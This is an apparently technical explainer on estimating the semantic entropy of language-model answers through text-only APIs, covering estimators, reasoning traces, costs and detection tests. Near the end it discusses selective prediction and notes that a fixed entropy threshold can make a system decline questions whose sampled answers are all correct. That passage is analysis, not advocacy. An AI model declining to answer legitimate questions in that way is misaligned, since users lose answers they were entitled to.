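The OpenAI-compatible interface for Google's Gemini models did not yet support log-probabilities, according to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in the forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, written in 2025 or earlier. The reply is too old to establish what Gemini returns now.

### Which estimators remain available

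Liang and colleagues distinguish four places to observe a model's uncertainty: the updates made by its components, its hidden states, its token probabilities and the meanings of its answers. A user of an API that returns only text can observe only the meanings. The table sorts the estimators by what they need beyond that text.

| What the estimator needs | Estimators |
|---|---|
| Cluster counts only | Discrete, Miller–Madow, jackknife, Chao–Shen, SENECA |
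| Counts and the classifier's entailment probabilities | The hybrid of McCabe and colleagues |
| Counts and an assumed number of possible meanings | James–Stein, Dirichlet with a fixed prior, the mixture of Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek |
| Counts and a prior trained on other questions | The estimator of Ciosek and colleagues without its lower limits |
| Sequence probabilities | Likelihood-weighted, leftover probability, Evidential Semantic Entropy, Bayesian with lower limits |
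| Control over how the model writes | Beam search, SDLG, diversity steering |

The hybrid works with a text-only API because its entailment probabilities come from the classifier that groups the answers, which users can run themselves.

The estimator of Ciosek and colleagues loses much of its advantage without sequence probabilities, because a trained prior alone cannot improve the AUROC when there are five or fewer answers.

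Methods that control generation are the hardest to use through an API. SDLG, for example, requires prefilling, in which the user supplies the beginning of the model's reply. Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject prefilled requests.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model first writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, and then its answer. Different traces can lead to the same answer, so the probability of an answer a is a sum over all possible traces r:

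P(a) = Σ P(r) P(a | r).

Here P(r) is the probability of the trace, and P(a | r) is the probability of the answer given that trace. Log-probabilities for the final answer would give only P(a | r), and only for the one trace the model sampled.

Suppose 60% of a model's traces date an event to 1998 and 40% date it to 1999. After each trace, the model has a 0.98 probability of answering with that trace's year and a 0.02 probability of answering with the other. The probability of "1998" is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.596, and that of "1999" is 0.404. The semantic entropy is 0.67 nats, but the entropy of the final answer after any single trace is only 0.10 nats.

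Estimators that use sequence probabilities give wrong results here. If one run gives "1998" with a reported probability of 0.98, a Bayesian estimator would treat 0.98 as the lower limit on that meaning's probability, although the true probability is 0.596. With two possible meanings, the entropy estimate could not exceed 0.10 nats. If another run gives "1999" with a reported probability of 0.98, the two lower limits add up to 1.96, but probabilities cannot sum to more than 1.

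Counting avoids the problem because each independent run draws a new trace and then an answer, so it ends in "1998" with probability 0.596. With ten runs, the discrete estimate averages 0.62 nats. The remaining shortfall of 0.05 nats is the usual small-sample bias.

Each run must generate its own reasoning trace. If someone generates one trace and samples ten answers after it, all ten depend on that trace. Most such sets of ten would be unanimous, and the entropy estimated from their counts would approach the 0.10 nats for that trace as the number of answers grew.

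Access to the trace's token probabilities would hardly help, because the product P(r)P(a | r) is a valid lower bound on P(a) but a tiny one. A trace of 300 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. OpenAI's models can write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per answer, which the API does not show.

If an interface returned the probability of every possible answer after each trace, one could average those probabilities over independent runs, which is a Rao–Blackwellised version of counting. In the example, this would reduce the variance of the estimated shares by only 8%, because nearly all the variation comes from differences between traces.

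Token limits can distort the counts. OpenAI warns that a reasoning model can reach the user's token limit before it answers, and the user still pays for the tokens. Suppose this happens to half of the traces that would have ended in "1999". The share of "1998" among the completed runs is then 0.74, and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.57 nats. Discarding the failed runs would hide this change. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first using these models.

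### What else changes the distribution

Counting estimates the entropy of whatever process produced the answers, including the effects of the provider's hidden settings. This is useful for measuring how variable a deployed system is, but estimates from two providers may differ only because their settings do.

Temperature is the most familiar of these settings. For the model with two single-token meanings of probability 0.9 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the entropy to about a fifth. If the provider does not disclose the temperature, one cannot tell from the counts how much of a low estimate is due to the model and how much to the temperature.

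Truncation can remove a meaning altogether. If the sampler keeps only the most likely tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability, the common meaning in this example covers that much on its own, so the rarer one is never sampled. The entropy of the sampled answers is then exactly 0, and drawing more samples cannot reveal the missing meaning.

Reasoning effort also matters because it changes the traces. The default differs between OpenAI's models, and a separate "pro" mode combines more of the model's work into each final answer. Estimates made at different effort levels or in different modes apply to different distributions.

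The estimators also assume the answers are independent. An application that stores replies and reuses them for identical requests breaks this assumption. Suppose the model gives five answers with five different meanings, and a cache returns each twice. The discrete estimate is still 1.61 nats, but the ten answers contain no singletons. Good–Turing would estimate the missing mass as 0 instead of 1, so Chao–Shen would make almost no correction.

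Prompt caching is usually harmless because it stores the model's processing of the prompt, and the model still generates a new answer each time. But when a question is repeated within one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers, and these can influence the new one. Some OpenAI models, including the GPT-5.6 family, also reuse their earlier reasoning by default when the request gives access to it. Each request should therefore start a new conversation.

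Reusing a seed can also produce duplicate samples. OpenAI's seed option, now deprecated, is meant to return the same result for repeated requests, though OpenAI does not guarantee that it will. Ten requests with the same seed may therefore amount to a single draw.

Watermarking, which marks text as machine-written, may also make samples dependent. Some watermarking methods choose tokens using numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding text, which can make repeated answers more alike. As of November 3, 2026, Anthropic watermarked text from Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it is unclear whether its method works this way.

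Finally, the model can change while answers are being collected. On October 4, OpenAI's list of models had a dated name for GPT-5.5, which fixes the version, but only undated names for the GPT-6 models. OpenAI has deprecated the "system fingerprint", a code in each response that helped users notice changes to the system behind the API. If a model always answers "1998" before an update and always "1999" after it, pooling five answers from each period gives an estimate of 0.69 nats, although each version's entropy is zero.

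Replacing the model that groups the answers may also produce different clusters from the same answers. Farquhar and colleagues grouped answers with GPT-3.5, whose main version OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

### The cost of 5, 10 and 20 answers

The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of sampled answers, n, but the number of meaning comparisons can grow with n². Checking every pair of answers in both directions takes n(n − 1) comparisons, but 2(n − 1) are enough if all the answers agree.

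The table also gives the cost of generating the answers at $50 per million output tokens, the price listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning tokens as output, so the last two columns assume totals of 500 and 10,000 tokens per answer.

| Answers | Comparisons if all agree | Comparisons at most | Cost at 500 tokens each | Cost at 10,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
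| 5 | 8 | 20 | $0.13 | $2.50 |
| 10 | 18 | 90 | $0.25 | $5.00 |
| 20 | 38 | 380 | $0.50 | $10.00 |

Sampling twenty answers instead of ten can more than quadruple the number of entailment checks. Two shortcuts reduce that number. Identical strings can go into one cluster without a check, and if the first answer of a pair does not entail the second, the reverse check can be skipped. If every first check fails, ten answers take 45 checks instead of 90.

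The choice of comparison model can matter more than either shortcut. If a reasoning model at the same price per token writes 300 tokens for each of 90 comparisons, the comparisons cost $1.35, more than five times as much as ten 500-token answers. A small entailment classifier avoids this expense.

Sending separate requests also means paying for the prompt each time. At GPT-6 Astra's input price of $10 per million tokens, a 10,000-token passage adds $0.10 per answer, or $1 for ten. Prompt caching can reduce this cost. On October 7, 2026, Anthropic cut the price of reading a cached prompt on Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 5% of the normal input price.

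Training a prior is expensive up front. The 20,000 training answers that Ciosek and colleagues used for each model and question set would cost $500 at 500 tokens each and $10,000 at 10,000 tokens each. A model update could require retraining the prior.

### A procedure that needs only counts

Ten answers are a reasonable starting point, because a sample of five often misses a meaning that has probability 0.1, and twenty answers can be expensive. The following steps use only the text of the answers.

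1. Record the model's full name, the date, the reasoning effort and any sampling settings. Keep them the same for all the questions to be compared.
2. Send ten separate requests close together in time, each in a new conversation, with no fixed seed and no stored replies. Set the token limit high enough for the model to finish reasoning.
3. Record any run that returns no answer. If there are several, raise the limit and repeat all ten runs, because replacing only the failed ones would favour answers that need less reasoning.
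4. Merge identical answers, then group the rest by meaning. Give refusals a cluster of their own.
5. Report the cluster sizes, the discrete estimate and one estimate that corrects for missing meanings, such as Chao–Shen or SENECA.

For the ten-answer example, the report would give cluster sizes of 6, 2, 1 and 1, a discrete estimate of 1.09 nats, a Chao–Shen estimate of 1.42 nats, and an estimated missing mass of 0.2. Readers can use the cluster sizes to apply any other count-based estimator.

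When the answers in a sample all agree or all differ, the count-based corrections give little information. The next table lists figures to report instead.

| Answers | All agree: total probability of other meanings that would go unseen 5% of the time | All differ: discrete estimate | All differ: fewest possible meanings that make this at least 5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.61 | 6 |
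| 10 | 0.26 | 2.30 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 3.00 | 71 |

If all ten answers agree, the report should give the estimate of 0 and add that other meanings could still have a total probability m of up to about 0.26, found by solving (1 − m)¹⁰ = 0.05. At that limit, the entropy would be 0.57 nats if a single other meaning had all of that probability, and higher if several shared it. Sampling ten more answers lowers the limit to 0.14 if they also agree, which is useful when missing a meaning would have serious consequences.

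If all ten answers differ in meaning, the report should give the entropy as "at least 2.30 nats". Corrected estimates range from about 3.5 to 4.8 nats, so a single corrected figure would mostly reflect the choice of method. A lower bound on the number of possible meanings is more informative. With 18 or fewer meanings, ten answers would all differ less than 5% of the time, whatever the probabilities of the meanings, so the model probably has at least 19. The ten answers are worth reading before reporting this bound, because a classifier that fails to match paraphrases produces the same counts.

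## Whether a more accurate estimate detects wrong answers better

Chao–Shen, the hybrid estimator and SENECA bring the estimate closer to the model's semantic entropy, but most users want a score that is higher for questions the model answers wrongly. AUROC measures how well the scores do this, and it depends only on their order. A correction that leaves the questions in the same order therefore does not change AUROC, however much error it removes.

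### The order of the split patterns

An estimator that uses only cluster sizes gives the same score to any two questions whose answers split into clusters of the same sizes. Five answers can split in 7 ways, ten in 42 and twenty in 627. The estimator's AUROC depends only on how it ranks these splits.

With five answers, Miller–Madow and the Dirichlet estimate put the seven patterns in the same order as counting. Chao–Shen does not.

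| Split of five answers | Counting | Chao–Shen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 3–2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.95 | 1.49 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 1.33 | 2.28 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 1.61 | 3.49 |

(The last Chao–Shen value uses the *infomeasure* library's rule for samples that all differ.)

The 4–1 split contains one singleton, so the estimated coverage is 0.8 and the shares shrink from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.64 and 0.16. They contribute 0.29 and 0.50 nats, for a total of 0.79. The 3–2 split has no singletons, so its shares stay at 0.6 and 0.4 and contribute 0.31 and 0.40 nats, for a total of 0.71. Chao–Shen therefore scores 4–1 above 3–2, which reverses the order that counting gives. The order of the 3–1–1 and 2–2–1 splits reverses for the same reason. If we assume one unseen meaning in each case, SENECA's formula gives 4–1 and 3–2 nearly equal scores of 0.75 and 0.76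 nats.

The answer the user sees is usually the model's most common one. If the model's probabilities are a fair guide to correctness, an answer with a share of 0.6 is more likely to be wrong than one with a share of 0.8, so the order that gives 3–2 the higher score should give the better warning.

Ranking answers by entropy can mislead even when Chao–Shen puts the entropies in the right order. Suppose one model gives one meaning with probability 0.8 and twenty others with probability 0.01 each, while a second model gives two meanings with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The first has the higher semantic entropy, 1.10 nats against 0.67. If each meaning's probability equals its chance of being right, the first model's most probable answer is right 80% of the time and the second's 60%, so ranking by exact entropy would flag the model that is right more often.

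Chao–Shen ranks a 4–1 split as more uncertain than a 3–2 split, which can be the better order if a question has two acceptable answers. Both answers in the 3–2 split may then be correct, while the single differing answer in the 4–1 split may be made up. On questions with one right answer, the reverse order, which counting gives, seems safer.

The disagreement can be larger with ten answers. Counting gives 0.64 nats to an 8–1–1 split and 0.69 to a 5–5 split. Chao–Shen raises the 8–1–1 estimate to 1.00 and leaves the 5–5 estimate at 0.69, so a model that splits its answers evenly between two options looks much less uncertain than one that gives the same answer eight times out of ten.

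The best possible ranking orders patterns by how much more often each occurs with wrong answers than with right ones. This ratio depends on the model and the questions, and finding it requires checking a set of answers against the truth.

### How little the order can change AUROC

Swapping the order of two patterns usually changes AUROC only slightly. Suppose a 4–1 split occurs for 15% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right answers, and a 3–2 split occurs for 15% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right answers. Moving 4–1 above 3–2 corrects the order of 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075 of all pairs of a wrong and a right answer, but makes the order wrong for 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.0150 of them, so AUROC falls by 0.0075.

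Unanimous samples leave even less room. Suppose all ten sampled answers agree for 40% of the questions that a model gets wrong and 80% of those it gets right. Every estimator based on counts alone, apart from some Bayesian ones, gives these samples a score of 0. The pairs then divide as follows:

- In 32% of pairs, both samples are unanimous. The scores tie, and a tie counts as half.
- In 48%, only the right answer's sample is unanimous, so the order is correct.
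- In 8%, only the wrong answer's sample is unanimous, so the order is wrong.
- In 12%, neither is unanimous, and the order depends on the estimator.

The first two groups contribute 0.16 and 0.48, so AUROC is at least 0.64 and at most 0.76. Ordering the other 41 patterns at random would give 0.70 on average. Real estimators put most patterns in the same order, so their AUROCs should differ by much less than 0.12. Breaking the ties between unanimous samples could add up to 0.16, but cluster sizes alone can't break them. Bayesian estimators with a fixed prior give all unanimous samples the same positive score.

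### Eleven scores compared

McCabe and colleagues compared eleven uncertainty scores on five models, using ten answers per question. To judge whether a model was right, they took a separate answer at a temperature of 0.1 and had GPT-4o-mini rate its consistency with the reference answer from 0 to 100.

To combine the results, they treated each comparison of two scores as a match won by the score with the higher AUROC. They simulated 100 matches for each pair of scores on each combination of model and question set, drawing each AUROC from a normal distribution fitted to its confidence interval. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each score i a strength sᵢ such that score i beats score j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). The table shows the 95% intervals for the resulting ranks.

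| Score | What it measures | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral count | Number of meanings, from entailment probabilities | 1–3 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | Spread of answers in a graph of their similarities | 1–3 |
| Hybrid count | Number of meanings, from singletons and the spectral count | 1–4 |
| Predictive entropy | Entropy over wordings | 3–4 |
| Hybrid entropy | Semantic entropy, corrected with the hybrid count | 4–5 |
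| Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy | Similarity between pairs of answers | 6 |
| Discrete estimator | Semantic entropy | 7–11 |
| Chao–Shen | Semantic entropy | 7–11 |
| Likelihood-weighted estimator | Semantic entropy | 7–11 |
| Number of clusters | Number of meanings in the sample | 7–11 |
| Good–Turing count | Number of meanings, from singletons | 7–11 |

Chao–Shen had a lower error than counting in all twenty of their accuracy comparisons, but the two are indistinguishable at detecting wrong answers. The hybrid entropy estimator was the most accurate and also the best of the four semantic entropy estimators at detecting wrong answers. Its accuracy may not be the reason, because it also uses extra information, the classifier's entailment probabilities, which differ between questions with the same cluster sizes.

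Those probabilities can break ties between samples whose answers all fall in one cluster. Suppose two such samples have ten answers each, and each answer counts as entailing itself with certainty. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.98 that any answer in the first sample entails any other, the spectral count is 1.02. If the probability is 0.8 in the second sample, the count is 1.22.

The other results fit this explanation. The spectral count, which doesn't estimate entropy, ranks above the hybrid entropy estimator. Among the scores that use only cluster sizes, the number of clusters falls in the same range as Chao–Shen. Graded similarity between answers therefore seems to matter more here than an accurate entropy estimate.

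The strong result for predictive entropy is surprising because semantic entropy's AUROC was about 0.1 higher in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues. McCabe and colleagues used different models and a different entailment classifier, and they had the classifier compare answers without giving it the question. Any of these differences could have weakened the cluster-based scores, so the ranking may not hold in another set-up.

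The rank intervals are also narrower than the evidence warrants. They depend on the number of simulated matches, which the experimenter chooses, and they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of models and question sets. The grouping into leaders and followers is more reliable than the exact ranks.

### SENECA on language models

McCabe and Huang ran a larger test with five models of 3.8 to 32 billion parameters and six question sets, again with ten answers per question. They used up to 1,000 questions from each set and left out the accompanying passages to make the questions harder. They pooled the AUROCs from the thirty pairs of model and question set in a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true AUROC to differ between pairs.

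Five corrected estimators had higher combined AUROCs than both counting and likelihood weighting: SENECA, Chao–Shen, James–Stein shrinkage, Chao–Wang–Jost (which also uses the meanings seen exactly twice), and an estimator for small samples by Bonachela and colleagues. McCabe and Huang conclude that such corrections improve the measurement of uncertainty in language models.

But the five differ by at most about 0.00055. Out of 10,000 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the best puts only five or six more in the correct order than the worst. Their accuracy differs far more. In the simulations with many equally likely categories, the typical error of James–Stein was nearly three times that of SENECA. If greater accuracy improved detection, SENECA should detect wrong answers clearly better than James–Stein.

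The spectral count again came first, the hybrid entropy estimator second, and SENECA-U third. SENECA-U is a version of SENECA that takes its number of meanings from the spectral count. Adding the similarity information thus helped SENECA more than its better estimate of the missing mass did. Like SENECA, SENECA-U returns 0 for every unanimous sample. That may be why it finished behind the hybrid, which can separate such samples.

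McCabe and Huang acknowledge that the task "does not strictly assess entropy estimation ability" and note that the best-performing method estimates the number of meanings.

### Counting and likelihood weighting in late 2026

Comparisons from late 2026 show almost no difference between counting and likelihood weighting. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) tested both as baselines for a new clustering method. With the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model, likelihood weighting had the higher AUROC on four of five question sets, by 0.002 to 0.012, while counting was higher by 0.013 on arithmetic problems. The average AUROC was 0.740 for likelihood weighting and 0.737 for counting. Each result had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04, larger than any of these differences, so they are little evidence that either method is better.

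Hoche and colleagues also found that the two estimators had nearly the same AUROC. They converted each score to a confidence, using a function fitted on separate questions, and measured calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers. The two estimators' calibration errors differed by at most 0.002 on any question set.

Other choices had much larger effects in the same study. Kernel Language Entropy, which uses graded similarities instead of clusters, averaged about 0.68. On WebQuestions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, counting had an AUROC of 0.490, slightly worse than guessing. The same estimator reached 0.716 with clusters from the encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained.

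Sequence probabilities can still help if the estimator uses them differently. Evidential Semantic Entropy and the Bayesian estimator of Ciosek and colleagues both improved on the standard estimators, and the Bayesian estimator's improvement was clearest with one or two answers. Like the hybrid, both use information that the counts do not contain.

### When the value itself matters

Deployed systems often answer only if a confidence score passes a threshold, which *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) calls selective prediction. A system that uses entropy as the score declines to answer when the estimate is too high.

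Flagging answers whose estimated entropy exceeds a threshold doesn't always require an accurate estimate. A developer can choose the threshold on questions with known answers, using the same model, estimator and number of samples as in deployment. If the estimator returns half the true entropy for every question, the best threshold is also half as high, and the system makes the same decisions.

The problem arises when the number of samples changes. The table shows an example in which a model's answers have ten equally likely meanings, so the true entropy is 2.30 nats, and the system declines to answer when the estimated entropy is above 1.6 nats.

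| Estimator | Average with five answers | Average with ten | Declines with five answers | Declines with ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1.35 | 1.77 | 30% | 85% |
| Chao–Shen | 2.47 | 2.38 | 81% | 98% |

With counting, the same system usually declines this question when it samples ten answers but usually answers it when it samples five. With five answers, the estimate exceeds the threshold only if all of them differ. It could never exceed a threshold of 2 nats, because the maximum counting estimate from five answers is 1.61 nats. The average Chao–Shen estimates for the two sample sizes are close to each other and to the true value, so the same threshold works much better for both.

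Comparing published entropies raises the same problem. If one study reports an average of 1.35 nats from five answers and another reports 1.77 from ten, the models may be equally uncertain. Researchers who have the cluster sizes can make the comparison fair by drawing five answers at random from each set of ten. This doesn't correct the bias, and it discards half of the larger sample.

AUROC also becomes sensitive to bias when the number of answers varies between questions, as it does when a system stops sampling early. Counting gives 1.61 nats for a question with five different answers. It gives the same score for a question with five pairs of matching answers, although the first sample suggests many unseen meanings and the second suggests few or none. A fixed sample size avoids this problem, as does an estimator with little bias.

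Some uses need the entropy itself. For example, a ranking is not enough to determine whether a new temperature setting has made a model's answers more varied, or by how much.

### Limits of the detection tests

The largest model McCabe and Huang tested had 32 billion parameters, and the largest McCabe and colleagues tested had 12 billion. Both tests asked for one brief sentence and allowed at most 100 tokens, too few for a long reasoning trace. The best models of late 2026 may give unanimous answers more often on such questions, which would leave count-based estimators even less variation to rank answers by. The models' answers might vary more on harder questions. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

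Automatic grading adds another source of error. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and found that 91% used software to judge correctness. Only 23% of those papers checked the software against human judgements.

Random grading errors shrink the differences between AUROC scores. If 10% of the answers marked wrong are really right and 10% of those marked right are really wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74 and one of 0.78 as 0.724. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.020 to 0.016.

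Grading errors that are related to the uncertainty score can change how uncertainty scores rank against each other. Ilia and Aziz had people judge the answers of four small models to 300 questions and ranked seven uncertainty scores by AUROC. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on TriviaQA, the score that ranked first under human judgement had an average rank of 1.5 with good automatic graders, but 6.0 with mediocre ones. Across their experiments, grading errors hurt the most informative scores the most.

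They also cite earlier work that found that answer length biases both graders and uncertainty scores. Raw sequence probabilities tend to be higher for shorter answers, so a grader that is also biased towards short answers could distort a comparison between likelihood weighting and counting.

McCabe and Huang repeated their test with a simple yes-or-no grading prompt and found no qualitative difference, which suggests that their results don't depend much on the prompt. The results could still depend on the grading model, Granite-4.0-H-Small, which was also one of the five models under test and so graded its own answers.

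Questions with several right answers limit how much a better entropy estimate can help detect wrong ones. One question in the POTATO set asks for a piece by Beethoven and has several hundred correct answers. If a model names ten different pieces, counting gives 2.30 nats and the library's version of Chao–Shen gives 4.82. The higher figure may well be closer to the model's entropy, but it makes a system with a fixed threshold more likely to decline to answer, even though all ten answers are right.

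A model can also fail in the opposite way, by repeating the same mistake in every sample. This may happen on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that McCabe and Huang use. Neither a better estimator nor more samples would reveal such a mistake.

Detecting errors that a model makes consistently takes a signal other than semantic entropy. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) also records the average token log-probability, because a consistently wrong model may still assign low probability to the words it generates. Liang and colleagues' mathematics example shows another possible sign. The sampled answers agreed, but the model's hidden state, the internal vector from which it computes the next token, lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Neither signal is available through an interface that returns only text. Pawar and colleagues combined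 token probabilities from all the sampled answers and still found it hard to identify errors that a model makes both consistently and confidently.
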